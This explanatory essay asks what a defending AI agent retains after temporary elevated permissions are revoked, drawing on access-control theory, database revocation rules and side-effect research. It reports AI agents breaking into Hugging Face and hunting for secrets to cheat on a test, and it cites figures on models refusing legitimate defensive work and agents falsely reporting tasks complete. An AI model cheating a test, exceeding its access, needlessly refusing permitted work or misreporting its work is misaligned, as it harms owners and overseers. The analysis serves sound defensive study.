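# What an AI Keeps After Its Temporary Permissions Are Revoked

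## Temporary access for a defending AI

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Some organisations now use agents to defend their computer systems against attackers, who may be people or other AI systems. A defending AI watches for intrusions, works out what the intruder has done and, if its owner allows it, cuts the intruder off. Vendors have begun to introduce such products. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Microsoft's Guardian Agents, which monitor other AI agents, restrict their access when they behave in risky ways and contain threats.

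A defending AI's permissions are the actions that the access rules let it take directly at a given moment. During an attack, the owner may decide that the usual permissions are too narrow, add others for a few hours, and revoke them once the danger has passed. Revoking them changes the access rules, but not whatever the AI read, copied, built or altered while it had the extra permissions. Some of that may still be useful to the AI, or to whoever controls it, long after the emergency.

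### How an agent gets access

An agent gets into a system much as an employee does. An administrator creates an account, the system's record of a user, and attaches permissions to it. To use the account, the agent presents a credential, which may be a password, a cryptographic key or a token (a string that a program uses in place of a password). The system checks the credential (authentication), then decides whether its rules allow the particular action (authorisation). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can pass the first check and fail the second. After authentication, the system usually opens a session, a period when it accepts further requests without fresh proof. Credentials and sessions can have an expiry, a time when they stop working automatically. Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission,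 whether by a person or by an automatic rule. For emergencies, many organisations also keep reserve accounts with far wider permissions than anybody uses day to day. Security staff call this "break-glass" access, after the pane over a fire alarm. Microsoft advises customers of its Entra login service to create at least two such accounts and to use them only when the normal administrative accounts are unavailable. Its *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* also asks customers to detect, log and investigate every use. A temporary elevation similarly gives an agent wider permissions, but these should lapse after a set time or when a task is complete.

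Much of the current advice favours giving agents short-lived access even for ordinary work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI agents should hand tasks to one another, recommends that an agent get access to sensitive systems only when a task requires it and for as long as the task lasts, with a human's approval where appropriate. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explain in NIST's *Back to the Future* why long-lived credentials are dangerous. Many tokens work for whoever presents them, and agents carry them across networks and tools where they can leak. Fisher and Galluzzo are warier of human approval, because an agent that keeps asking for access trains its user to click "allow" without reading. An agent responding to a security incident has many such requests to make.

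The alternative is to settle the permissions beforehand, following the rule of least privilege, under which each user holds only the permissions that its task requires. This is difficult with a defending AI because its task depends largely on what the attacker does. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are hard to predict. It lists security agents among its possible use cases and describes their risk as elevated because security data is so sensitive. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the replies and is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence").

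### What an attack asks of the defender

A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, gives some idea of the work involved. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI later said that it had been testing the models responsible, and that they had searched Hugging Face's servers for secret information they could use to cheat on the test.

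Language models helped detect the intrusion by sorting real signals from the daily noise. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyze the full log of the intrusion, which had more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and distinguished real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, when it would usually take days.

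All of that is reading and reasoning. Removing the intruder also required changes that an agent limited to reading logs cannot make, such as rebuilding machines and replacing stolen credentials. It is unclear how much of this work Hugging Face let its agents do. The company credits AI with the detection and analysis and lists the repairs as its own work, while OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the activity. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how an AI behaves with wide administrative permissions. It is better evidence of why an owner would be tempted to grant them, because an attacker that takes thousands of actions in a few days benefits whenever a repair has to wait for a person to log in.

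### Permissions and refusals

The obstacle that Hugging Face did report came from AI providers' safety systems, not from permissions. Its staff first sent the log to leading commercial models, which run on their providers' machines. The safety systems blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which by Hugging Face's later account "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which has published the trained parameters so that others can run the model themselves. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left the company.

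When Hugging Face wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", it did not yet know whose models had broken in. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, later explained that OpenAI had been running the models with reduced refusals on hacking tasks for the test. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

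Some blocking of legitimate work is deliberate. In a statement of 30 June 2026, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, Anthropic said it had set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect harmful cybersecurity requests, to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign. In the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), Jaya Baloo, security chief at the vendor Aisle, says the skill that helps someone develop an exploit also helps with incident response. A filter that sees only the request therefore has little basis for telling the two uses apart.

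An owner who wants more from a defending AI can loosen its permissions or its refusals, which are separate. Permissions belong to the systems that the AI works on, and the owner's administrators can change them. Refusals come from the model's training or the provider's filters, so the owner's access rules don't affect them. Hugging Face had every right to read its own log, and it could have given the hosted models administrator accounts on every cluster it owned, but the filters would still have stopped the analysis. Conversely, a model that refuses nothing but has no account anywhere can explain a piece of malware pasted into it, but it cannot disconnect the machine running that malware.

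Telling a model that it has permission does not reliably stop it from refusing legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how three models responded to 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request served a legitimate defence, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off a system's weak points. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated their authorisation, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Students might have mentioned their role mainly when they were asking for something delicate, which would produce the same difference. Campbell and colleagues partly addressed this by rewriting the requests without the claim,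 and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

These figures are a poor guide to current models. The three models date from 2024, and the count includes vague, evasive answers along with flat refusals. Log analysis drew no refusals in the competition, but the filters blocked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's log contained live attack code, and Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards only weeks before. Campbell and colleagues' conclusion about agents does not depend on the exact rates. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the work by hand, but an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. Its owner would then bear the risk of having granted it wide permissions without getting any defence.

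The two kinds of loosening also end differently. An administrator ends a permission by changing a rule. A provider that has relaxed its filters for one customer can tighten them again. But if an open-weight model never had refusals and runs on the owner's own machines, only the owner can decide whether to add them. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for Talos, the research group of the security vendor Cisco, regards that as an advantage. He argues that defenders need what he calls operational sovereignty, the final say over what their own AI may do.

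### A hospital under attack

In a hypothetical case, an intruder has entered a hospital's network and is moving from machine to machine faster than the staff can follow. The hospital's defending AI is normally allowed to read security alerts and suggest actions to the staff, but the head of security grants it elevated access for six hours. Emergency access is a familiar idea in hospitals. The University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* cites the US health-data rule that requires an emergency access procedure as part of access controls covering software programs as well as people.

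For the six hours the AI holds five permissions that it did not have before.

| Permission | Use in the defence |
|---|---|
| Read logs and secrets (stored passwords, keys and tokens) | Trace the intruder's path and find out which secrets the intruder has seen |
| Isolate machines | Cut an infected computer off from the network before the intruder moves on |
| Create service accounts (accounts for programs, not people) | Run scanning and monitoring tools across the hospital |
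| Issue credentials | Let those tools log in, and give staff new credentials in place of stolen ones |
| Write to suppliers | Warn the firms that maintain the scanners and the laboratory software, and ask them for help |

At hour six an administrator withdraws all five permissions.

The example is simple in two ways. Only the AI's permissions change, since the hospital chose and tested the model beforehand and the model's refusals are the same before, during and after the six hours. The AI also does its job honestly. It reads a password to the pharmacy system because the intruder may have read it too, and it creates an account because a scanning tool needs one. Even so, at hour seven the AI has read a password that still opens the pharmacy system unless someone has changed it.

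Can the hospital undo such an expansion, leaving the AI in the position it would have been in without any of the permissions? And which of the five permissions leave a lasting gain, meaning something the AI, its copies or its successors can do after hour six only because of the grant?

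## Permission, authority and capability

When the administrator withdraws the five permissions at hour six, the hospital's access rules return to what they were before the attack. Whether the AI's abilities do too depends on how we define ability. Computer scientists have long distinguished between what the rules let a program do directly (its permission) and what it can bring about with the help of others (its authority). For a defending AI, we need a third term, capability, which also includes what the AI can do with what it knows.

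### Alice, Bob and the password file

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines permission as the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly. An object is anything with its own access rule, such as a file or another program. Authority is broader and covers the effects a program may cause on objects, either directly through its own permission or indirectly through permitted interactions with other programs.

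In their example, the system's rules let Alice read /etc/passwd, the file where Unix systems list their user accounts, but don't let Bob read it. Alice may also send messages to Bob. If she reads the file and sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it without having permission. His authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and to talk to him, and on how she behaves. If she stops sending copies, Bob keeps the ones he already has but loses the authority, even though no access rule has changed.

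Specialists still find "permission" and "authority" hard to distinguish. In *Permity*, a mailing list post, Nicol (2026) complained that the words are nearly synonyms in ordinary English and proposed new ones. Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that contains a home page, so someone who looked only at permissions might think secrets were safe there. But the server shows the page to anyone who asks, so every visitor has the authority to see it.

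Permission can also outlast authority. Suppose Alice wants Bob to use a third program, Carol, for a limited time. She gives Bob an intermediary that forwards his messages to Carol, rather than direct access, and later she switches the forwarding off. Bob still has permission to send messages to the intermediary, but they no longer affect Carol. Miller and Shapiro use this old design, the Caretaker, to explain why other researchers had wrongly concluded that such systems cannot revoke access. Those researchers were looking for a withdrawn permission, but the Caretaker cuts off access without withdrawing one. A security officer who lists everyone with permission to use Carol would also miss Bob, even while his messages are getting through.

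The difference also affects the rule of least privilege. Miller and Shapiro think it is unclear whether the rule means the least permission or the least authority, and they consider the gap enormous. Writing to suppliers looks like the smallest of the hospital AI's five permissions, but it extends the AI's authority to the scanners if a supplier can log in to them remotely and does what the AI asks.

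### De jure and de facto transfer

Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction from Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). Earlier models of access control covered the movement of rights but not the movement of information. One could use such a model to prove that a user would never get the right to read a file, but the user might still find out what was in it.

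Bishop and Snyder therefore separate two ways of acquiring information. In a *de jure* transfer, the user acquires it by using a direct right. In a *de facto* transfer, the user acquires it, usually with other people's help, without necessarily getting the right. (They call the direct right "authority", which is confusing, since it corresponds to Miller and Shapiro's "permission".)

The example has three users, Abel, Baker and Charlie. Abel can take rights from Baker, so he takes the right to read Baker's file and reads it, which is a de jure transfer. Baker has no right to read Charlie's file, but the two share a mailbox. Baker asks Charlie to copy the file into the mailbox and reads it there, which is a de facto transfer. Abel can then take Baker's right to read the mailbox and see text that Charlie may have meant only for Baker.

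A copy is not quite as good as the right to read the original. Baker has to rely on Charlie to copy the file completely and accurately, and later changes to the file don't reach the copy. Similarly, a defending AI's memory of a network's layout is correct at hour six but becomes less accurate as the hospital replaces machines.

To find out who could learn what, Bishop and Snyder draw users and files as points and rights as solid arrows between them. Four rules add dashed arrows wherever information could flow. For example, if Charlie can write to a mailbox and Baker can read it, one rule adds a dashed arrow from Baker to Charlie. Other rules add and delete solid arrows. For any two points, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the diagram whether information could pass from one to the other.

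The rule for deleting rights, "remove", applies only to solid arrows. The dashed arrows represent possible transfers, and some might disappear if they are recalculated after a right is deleted, so they don't show what knowledge survives revocation. The diagram has no mark for a transfer that has already happened. Before a grant, an owner wants to know what the AI could learn, but afterwards the owner needs records of what it read to find out what it did learn. Without such records, the cautious course is to assume that the AI read everything it could have.

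Bishop and Snyder are similarly cautious in assuming that all users cooperate perfectly. They concede that this may be prudent but is perhaps not very realistic, and they suggest counting how many people a transfer would need, since a large conspiracy is harder to recruit. In a later report, *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop argued that information flow is in many ways the more important question, because many security policies exist to prevent the release of information as well as the theft of rights.

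### The definitions of 2016

Permission and authority, in Miller's sense, had only informal definitions until Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, wrote them as formulas for a small programming language. Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, restates the formulas. They start from a program *P* and its state *σ*, which records the objects that exist and what each one refers to. The current permission of an object *o*, written *CP(σ, o)*, is the set of objects that *o* can access directly: itself, the objects it holds references to and, while it is running, those in its local variables. Its eventual permission is

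$$EP(P,\sigma,o)=\bigcup_{\sigma' \in EW(P,\sigma)} CP(\sigma',o)\cap dom(\sigma)$$

Here *EW(P, σ)* is the set of states that the program can reach from *σ*, and *dom(σ)* is the set of objects that already exist. So *o* has eventual permission for an existing object if *o* has direct access to that object in at least one reachable state.

Current authority is the set of objects that a call to *o* could alter. Eventual authority is the union of these sets over all reachable states, by analogy with eventual permission.

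The formula requires only one reachable state, so a six-hour permission counts as much as a permanent one. Before the attack, the AI's eventual permission already includes the right to read the pharmacy password if the head of security might grant it. At hour seven, it includes that right only if somebody might grant it again. The formula has no term for how long a permission lasted or what the AI did with it.

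Working out either eventual set requires knowing how the program behaves. For cases where the behaviour is unknown, Drossopoulou and colleagues offer looser bounds. One relies on a description of the behaviour, and another, which they call topological, relies only on how the objects are connected. Miller and Shapiro had already explained that such a bound can reliably rule something out, but can otherwise show only that it may be possible.

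Koepe illustrates the definitions with a program of four objects. Object *b* holds a reference to *a* and contains code that adds one to a number stored in *a*, so it has both permission and authority. Object *d* has no reference to *a* but can have *b* do the adding, which gives it authority without permission. Object *c* holds a reference to *a*, but its own code never uses it, so *c* has permission without authority.

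This last result appears to contradict Miller, who co-wrote the 2016 paper but insisted in Nicol's thread that permission never exceeds authority. The two positions are compatible if Miller used "authority" to mean what the system would let *c* do, whatever code *c* contained. The formula takes *c*'s actual code into account, so an object that never uses its access has no authority. The choice of definition hardly matters for a simple object, but it matters for an AI, which can learn to use access that it could not use before.

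The formula is also narrower than the 2003 definition, because it counts only changes to an object. When Bob reads his copy of the password file, the file stays the same, so he has no authority over it under the formula. Much of what the hospital's AI does during the attack is reading, which the 2003 definition fits better.

### Why revocation does not reach knowledge

In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program can use a file or another program only if it has a reference to it. Only data, such as the number 3, needs no such permission. If Alice can work out which number she wants, "whether 3 or your private key, she can have it", so she is limited only by what she knows or can feasibly compute.

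A private key, a secret that proves its owner's identity, is a very long number. The model's access rules don't forbid a program to hold that number. The key is safe because there are too many possible numbers for anyone to guess the right one. Access rules protect it indirectly, by keeping people from reading the places where its owner stores it. Once the AI has read the key, it no longer has to guess, even if its access to the storage is later revoked. This is true whether the AI keeps the key in its working memory or in a file, as long as it can retrieve it.

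In the model, data provides information but not access. A key works only because some other program accepts it. The hospital can therefore change the pharmacy password instead of making the AI forget it, and the old password will no longer work. This only works for secrets that somebody can replace. If the AI has noticed that the backup server has no alarm, the hospital has to install one.

### Capability and its four parts

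An agent's capability, in the ordinary sense, is what it can actually bring about. That depends on its skill, information, resources and access. Skill is what the agent can do with the material it has, such as working out an intruder's path from a log. Information is the particular facts it holds or can look up. Resources are the computing time, money and tools it can use for a task. Access includes all its routes to a system, such as its own permissions and any people or programs that act on its requests.

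| Part of capability | Example in the hospital | After the permissions end |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Reading malware, writing a repair script | The same |
| Information | The pharmacy password, the layout of the network | The same at first, then gradually out of date |
| Resources | Computing time, scanning tools | The same, except for any that the AI could use only through the permissions |
| Access | Its accounts, staff who follow its advice | The AI loses the withdrawn permissions and keeps any other routes |

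Revoking an AI's permissions removes its access and any resources that depended on that access, but not its skills or the information it gained. The information is more worrying than the skills, because the AI's job included reading secrets and tracing routes. The AI got most of its skills from training that ended before the attack began, so it would have had them without the temporary permissions.

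The four parts depend on one another. To log in to an account, for example, an agent needs both the password and access to the login page. An agent can therefore gain something during a grant that has no effect until it gets a missing part from somewhere else.

In computer security, a "capability" is a single thing that both identifies a resource and authorises some kind of access to it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) calls the term confusing, because people who talk about a system's capabilities usually mean what it does, not the permissions it holds. When someone opens a document in a word processor, most computers give the program the file's name, and the program could also open any of that person's other files. In a capability system, the program would instead receive a capability, which is a handle that works only for that document.

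This usage is still current. In *SADRA* (2026), an access-control design, each capability includes a set of permissions, and a capability derived from it can never include more permissions than the original. Such a capability belongs under access in the table. An owner who revokes all of an agent's capabilities in the security sense does not remove its skill or its information.

### Testing the terms

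In the easiest case, an AI has permission but lacks skill. Suppose the hospital's AI may isolate any machine but doesn't know the command for one old X-ray controller. It has permission, and by Miller's statement it has authority too, because the controller would obey the right command. It still can't isolate the controller. If a technician tells it the command, its capability grows without any change to the rules. This AI is much like Koepe's object *c*, and a reviewer who looked only at permissions would not notice the change.

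A known password for a forbidden account is a harder case, because "forbidden" has two meanings. The head of security can tell the AI not to use the pharmacy account, or the pharmacy system can refuse the login. Nicol suggested that permission is social, something a policy allows. Karp disagreed and defined permission as the ability to invoke something. By his definition, an order that no machine enforces does not remove permission. Rob Meijer, another member of the list, compared the problem to lending someone a car. The borrower can drive it to the hospital, as the owner intended, but can also drive it into a canal, because the owner has no technical way to allow only the hospital trip.

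At hour seven, the AI's own accounts give it no permission in the pharmacy system. However, the pharmacy system checks the password and not who is typing it, so it gives whoever logs in all the permissions of the account. Miller and Shapiro write that permission is relative to a frame of reference, whereas authority is invariant, and something similar is true here. Whether the AI has permission depends on whether one goes by the hospital's list of accounts or the pharmacy's login check, but the AI can change a prescription either way. It has that capability until somebody changes the password or cuts off its route to the login page.

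An AI with no permission and no password still has authority if a technician runs whatever commands it suggests. Bob is in the same position in the password file example. The AI keeps this authority for as long as the technician cooperates, and revoking its permissions does not change that.

A helper can misuse its permissions on someone else's behalf without detecting it. Habitat Chronicles retells a true story about a company that rented out computer time and let customers use its compiler, a program that turns written code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but customers did not. When somebody named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, the compiler overwrote the billing records, and nobody was charged for that day's work. Specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy.

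A former administrator who has lost every account but remembers the network may have no permission, no useful authority and no valid password, and so may be unable to do anything. But if the administrator and a stranger each get hold of the same junior employee's login, the administrator already knows where the backups are and which machines nobody monitors. The stranger has to find out, and may set off alarms in the process. The administrator's knowledge was a lasting gain, even though it had no effect until some access came with it. An AI that gets a second grant of permission a month after the first is in the administrator's position.

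### Does authority already cover all this?

One could object that capability is unnecessary as a third term. If authority includes every effect an agent may cause through other programs, it includes logging in with a remembered password, since the login page is a program that accepts the right string. The formal definitions seem to support this. Eventual authority depends on how a particular program behaves from a particular state, and a password in the program's memory is part of that state. A calculation of authority from a complete description of the AI and the hospital should therefore reflect the difference the password makes.

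The objection is probably right about that ideal calculation, and treating authority and capability as separate quantities that an owner could add together would be a mistake. But the calculation needs a program whose behaviour somebody can describe, like Koepe's four objects, and nobody can list everything an AI agent might do from a given state. An owner can instead work out the looser bound from how accounts and machines are connected. That bound gives "maybe" for any agent that can reach the pharmacy's login page, whether or not it has ever seen the password. The result is therefore the same at hour seven as it was before the attack, and it doesn't reflect what the AI gained from the grant.

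Authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense also leaves out some things an agent can do. They consider only effects that travel along permitted routes in correctly working programs, and they set aside covert channels, which carry information by routes the rules don't recognise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face plainly had the capability to enter its clusters, but they had no permission to do so, and it would be odd to say that the company's rules gave them authority there.

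Matt Rice, another participant in Nicol's thread, wanted a third word for a related reason. "Authority" sounds like authorisation, so people hear a contradiction when someone has authority without permission. Rice preferred "ability", which doesn't suggest that anybody approved. Miller replied that the existing words were fine and that the difficulty was teaching people the distinction, much as physicists once had to learn to separate heat from temperature. The existing words may be enough for designing a program, where the aim is to limit what any code could do. But an owner who learns only that the AI still has authority over the pharmacy after a grant ends doesn't know whether to change a password, close an account or speak to a technician.

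## What it would mean to undo a grant

When the administrator withdraws the five permissions at hour six, she may tell the head of security that she has undone the grant. She could mean only that the AI can no longer use the permissions. She could mean that it has also lost its derived access, which is access through anything it created or obtained under the grant, such as a new account or a copied key. Or she could mean that the AI can do no more than if the hospital had never made the grant.

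Since 1974, computer scientists have had a way to stop a permission from being used, and since 1976 they have had a rule for removing much of the access derived from it. Undoing a grant in the last sense is harder, and even defining that sense takes some care.

### Switching off a permission

Alice can end Bob's use of Carol with an intermediary called the Caretaker, which goes back to a design David Redell described in 1974. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, explains that the Caretaker has two parts. Bob gets the forwarding part, and Alice keeps the control part, which his messages pass through. When she revokes his access, the control part discards its reference to Carol.

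If Bob has let a friend, Ted, use Carol too, he can only have given Ted the forwarding part, because that is all he ever had. Alice's command therefore cuts off Ted and anyone Ted shared it with, even if she doesn't know they exist. Long chains of forwarders might be slow, but according to Miller and colleagues, the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS dealt with this by remembering where each chain led.

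The hospital could grant its isolation permission through a forwarder. The AI, and any scanning tool it had connected to the forwarder, would send requests to isolate a machine there. Once the administrator switched the forwarder off, neither could isolate anything. But switching off a forwarder blocks only future messages. If the AI had used one to get the pharmacy password at hour two, it would still have the password.

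### Why use can continue after revocation

Many systems check a permission once and store the result, because checking takes time. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes this practice in System R, a database system that IBM was then developing. System R checked a user's permission on a table once per transaction, a group of commands that the database treats as a unit. A user who passed the check kept access until the transaction ended, even if somebody revoked the permission in the meantime.

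Tokens can cause a longer delay. Many services accept any unexpired token with a valid signature, without checking with the system that issued it. If the AI gets a one-hour token ten minutes before hour six, such a service will accept it for fifty minutes after the revocation. An open session may last even longer. The hospital can issue shorter-lived tokens, make services check with the issuer every time, or close the sessions itself, but it has to do these things separately from changing the access rule.

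An agent may also have started work that finishes later. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) deals with messages, reservations and half-completed changes that an agent has already passed to other systems. It proposes a protocol that certifies when no remaining work can use a withdrawn grant to get a protected change accepted. Revoking everything further down the chain can miss a prepared change that is already with a system outside the chain, and it can also take access away from programs that other people's work depends on.

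Sometimes the owner does not know whether an action happened. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) discusses requests that time out without a reply. If the AI's last request before hour six was to issue a credential and no reply came, the hospital has to find out whether that credential exists. The paper recommends recording which version of a grant authorised each operation and checking whether anyone has revoked it since.

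### The System R rule

Griffiths and Wade wanted users to share tables without a central administrator. In System R, whoever creates a table has every privilege on it and can grant those privileges to others. The creator can also let recipients grant them in turn, which produces chains of grants. The database needs a rule for what happens to the later grants in a chain when somebody revokes an earlier one.

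Their rule is that the permission records must look as if the revoked grant "had never occurred". If $G_1, \dots, G_n$ are the grants in order and $R_i$ revokes $G_i$, then

$$G_1,\dots,G_{i-1},G_i,G_{i+1},\dots,G_n,R_i \;\equiv\; G_1,\dots,G_{i-1},G_{i+1},\dots,G_n$$

where the sign ≡ means that the two sequences leave the same permission records. The lecture slides in Purdue University's *The Griffith-Wade Scheme* describe the mechanism as essentially unchanged in later database systems.

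Suppose A has created a table, and users make the following grants of read access. Each grant also allows the recipient to grant that access to others.

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 5 | A grants to D |
| 10 | A grants to B |
| 20 | B grants to C |
| 30 | D grants to B |

A now revokes the grant to B. The result should be the same as if the list were replayed without the grant at time 10. In that replay, A's grant to D succeeds. B's grant to C fails because B has no access to give at time 20. D's grant to B then succeeds. So B keeps access through D, and C loses it.

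The database gets this result without a replay, because it stores the time of each grant. It deletes A's grant to B and finds the earliest remaining grant that lets B pass the privilege on, which is D's at time 30. It then deletes every grant that B made before that time, including the one to C. If C had granted access to anyone, the database would repeat the procedure for C.

Timestamps prevent two people from keeping each other's access alive after the original grant is revoked. Suppose A granted access to B, B granted it to C, and C, who had no other source, granted it back to B. If the rule left B's grants alone as long as B had any other source of access, B and C would both keep their access indefinitely after A's revocation, each as the other's only source. But because B granted to C before C granted to B, the database deletes B's grant to C, and then C's grant to B. The same rule would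 prevent two AI agents from keeping each other's access alive this way.

In 1978, Ronald Fagin corrected a flaw in the original version. When one user made the same grant to another twice, System R recorded only the earlier time. Suppose B repeats the grant to C at time 40, after D has given B access. This later grant would have succeeded even if A had never granted anything to B, so C ought to keep access. But System R recorded only time 20, so it deletes the grant. Fagin's version records both grants and deletes only the earlier one, and he proved that it gives the correct result.

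### Should C lose access?

The System R rule is one policy among several. *VERA* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, removes only the access that depends entirely on the withdrawn grant. If *G* is the diagram of all grants and *e* is the grant being withdrawn, the agents that lose access are

$$\operatorname{reach}(G)\setminus\operatorname{reach}(G\setminus\{e\})$$

or those that a chain of grants reached before the revocation but no chain reaches afterwards. In the example, a chain still runs from A through D and B to C, so C keeps access. Under this rule it doesn't matter that B had no other source when B made the grant.

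In *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) think that cascading revocation is often too disruptive. If a company revokes privileges that an employee no longer needs after a promotion, everyone who received access from that employee loses it too, and somebody has to grant it again. They propose non-cascading revocation, which rewrites the employee's grants as if the revoker had made them. C would keep access, and the records would show a grant from A to C at time 20. Since A never made that grant, they suggest either telling A about it or keeping a log of who actually made it.

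Griffiths and Wade were concerned about the opposite problem. A may want C to lose access whatever other grants B holds, but A can't see B's other sources and so can't predict whether revoking B's grant will do that. They solve this by letting users label a grant. Revoking it then removes everything the recipient passed on under the same label, even if the recipient has the same privilege from someone else. This is close to how Redell's forwarder works.

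The policies differ further if D grants access to B earlier, at time 15. B then has another source of access when it grants access to C at time 20.

| Policy | C's access if D grants to B at 30 | C's access if D grants to B at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| System R, by time | Lost | Kept |
| Remove only what depends entirely on A's grant | Kept | Kept |
| Non-cascading | Kept, now from A | Kept |
| A and B use the same label | Lost | Lost |

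The hospital would probably want more than one of these. The service accounts for the emergency scanners should disappear at hour six, so a label would suit them. The nurses whose stolen credentials the AI replaced should keep their logins when the AI loses its permissions, so their credentials need a non-cascading revocation.

All of these policies need a record of who granted what. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), an agent schedules a data export, and the organisation then revokes the grant to the agent's manager. The export is still authorised only if the agent had an independent grant. A list of which agents had access before the revocation may not show whether it did, so a hospital that keeps a list of current permissions but no history may be unable to tell which accounts to close.

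Suspending the AI is not a substitute for revocation. Bertino and colleagues also propose "negative authorizations", which block a user's privileges without deleting them, so the user's earlier grants to other people remain in force. If the administrator only blocked the AI, its scanning tools would keep working, and the AI could not withdraw their access while the block lasted.

### What the permission records leave out

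Suppose C had the right to change the table before losing access. If C changed a salary at time 25, the new salary stays in the table after the revocation, and restoring the old one is a separate job.

Copies also survive revocation. In System R, a user can define a view, which always shows the current contents of another table. If C loses all access to the underlying table, the database deletes C's view of it. But if C copied the rows into a new table, C keeps every privilege on that table as its creator. Griffiths and Wade say explicitly that they do not try to stop authorised users from copying data to places where unauthorised users can read it.

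The rule therefore leaves only the permission records as if the grant had never occurred. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* similarly concludes that revoking an agent's access can block later reads but can't recall information that somebody has already received, and that information the agent's workflow has stored needs its own controls. At hour seven, the hospital's permission records could exactly match those from before the attack while the AI still knew the pharmacy password. To detect this, the hospital has to compare what the AI can do with what it could have done if the grant had never occurred.

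### Measuring lasting gain

For a particular goal, the lasting gain from a grant is the best success the agent can reach after revocation minus the best it could have reached without the grant. In symbols, for a goal *g*,

$$L_g = V_g(s)-V_g(s')$$

Here *s* is the state of the world after revocation, including the agent's memory, and *s′* is what that state would have been at the same moment if the owner had never made the grant. $V_g$ is the agent's chance of achieving the goal within some fixed period if it does as well as it can.

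Suppose for now that the hospital's staff would have stopped the attack by themselves, so the network is in the same condition either way. The AI has a week to achieve each goal. The probabilities below are invented.

| Goal | With the grant, after revocation | Without the grant | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a prescription in the pharmacy system | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Get the scanner supplier to change a setting | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
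| Get a machine isolated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The AI can still change a prescription because it remembers the password and nobody has replaced it. The supplier is more likely to do what the AI asks because they worked together during the attack. To isolate a machine, the AI again has to suggest it to the staff, who agree as often as they would have if it had never had the permission. The isolation permission may have been the most drastic of the five while it lasted, but it left the AI no better able to get a machine isolated.

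If the hospital changes the pharmacy password, the AI's chance of changing a prescription falls from 0.95 to 0.02, and the lasting gain falls to zero, even though the AI still remembers the old password.

### Where the measure comes from

Lasting gain adapts two measures from research on side effects, which studies how to stop an agent from damaging things that its instructions don't mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with how easily an agent can get from a state *x* to a state *y*:

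$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}$$

The agent follows the best available policy *π*, a rule for choosing actions, and *N* is the number of steps it takes. The discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1, and below 1 it makes slow routes count for less. Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state *s′*:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

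where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state with the vase intact, so it gets a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose this over a simpler test of whether the agent can return to the baseline. An agent that breaks one vase fails the simpler test as badly as an agent that breaks a hundred. Similarly, if the hospital asked only whether everything was back to normal, it would get the same answer for one leaked password as for a hundred.

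Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. They call their method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each written as a reward function $R_i$. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect for that goal if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

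$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal R|}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

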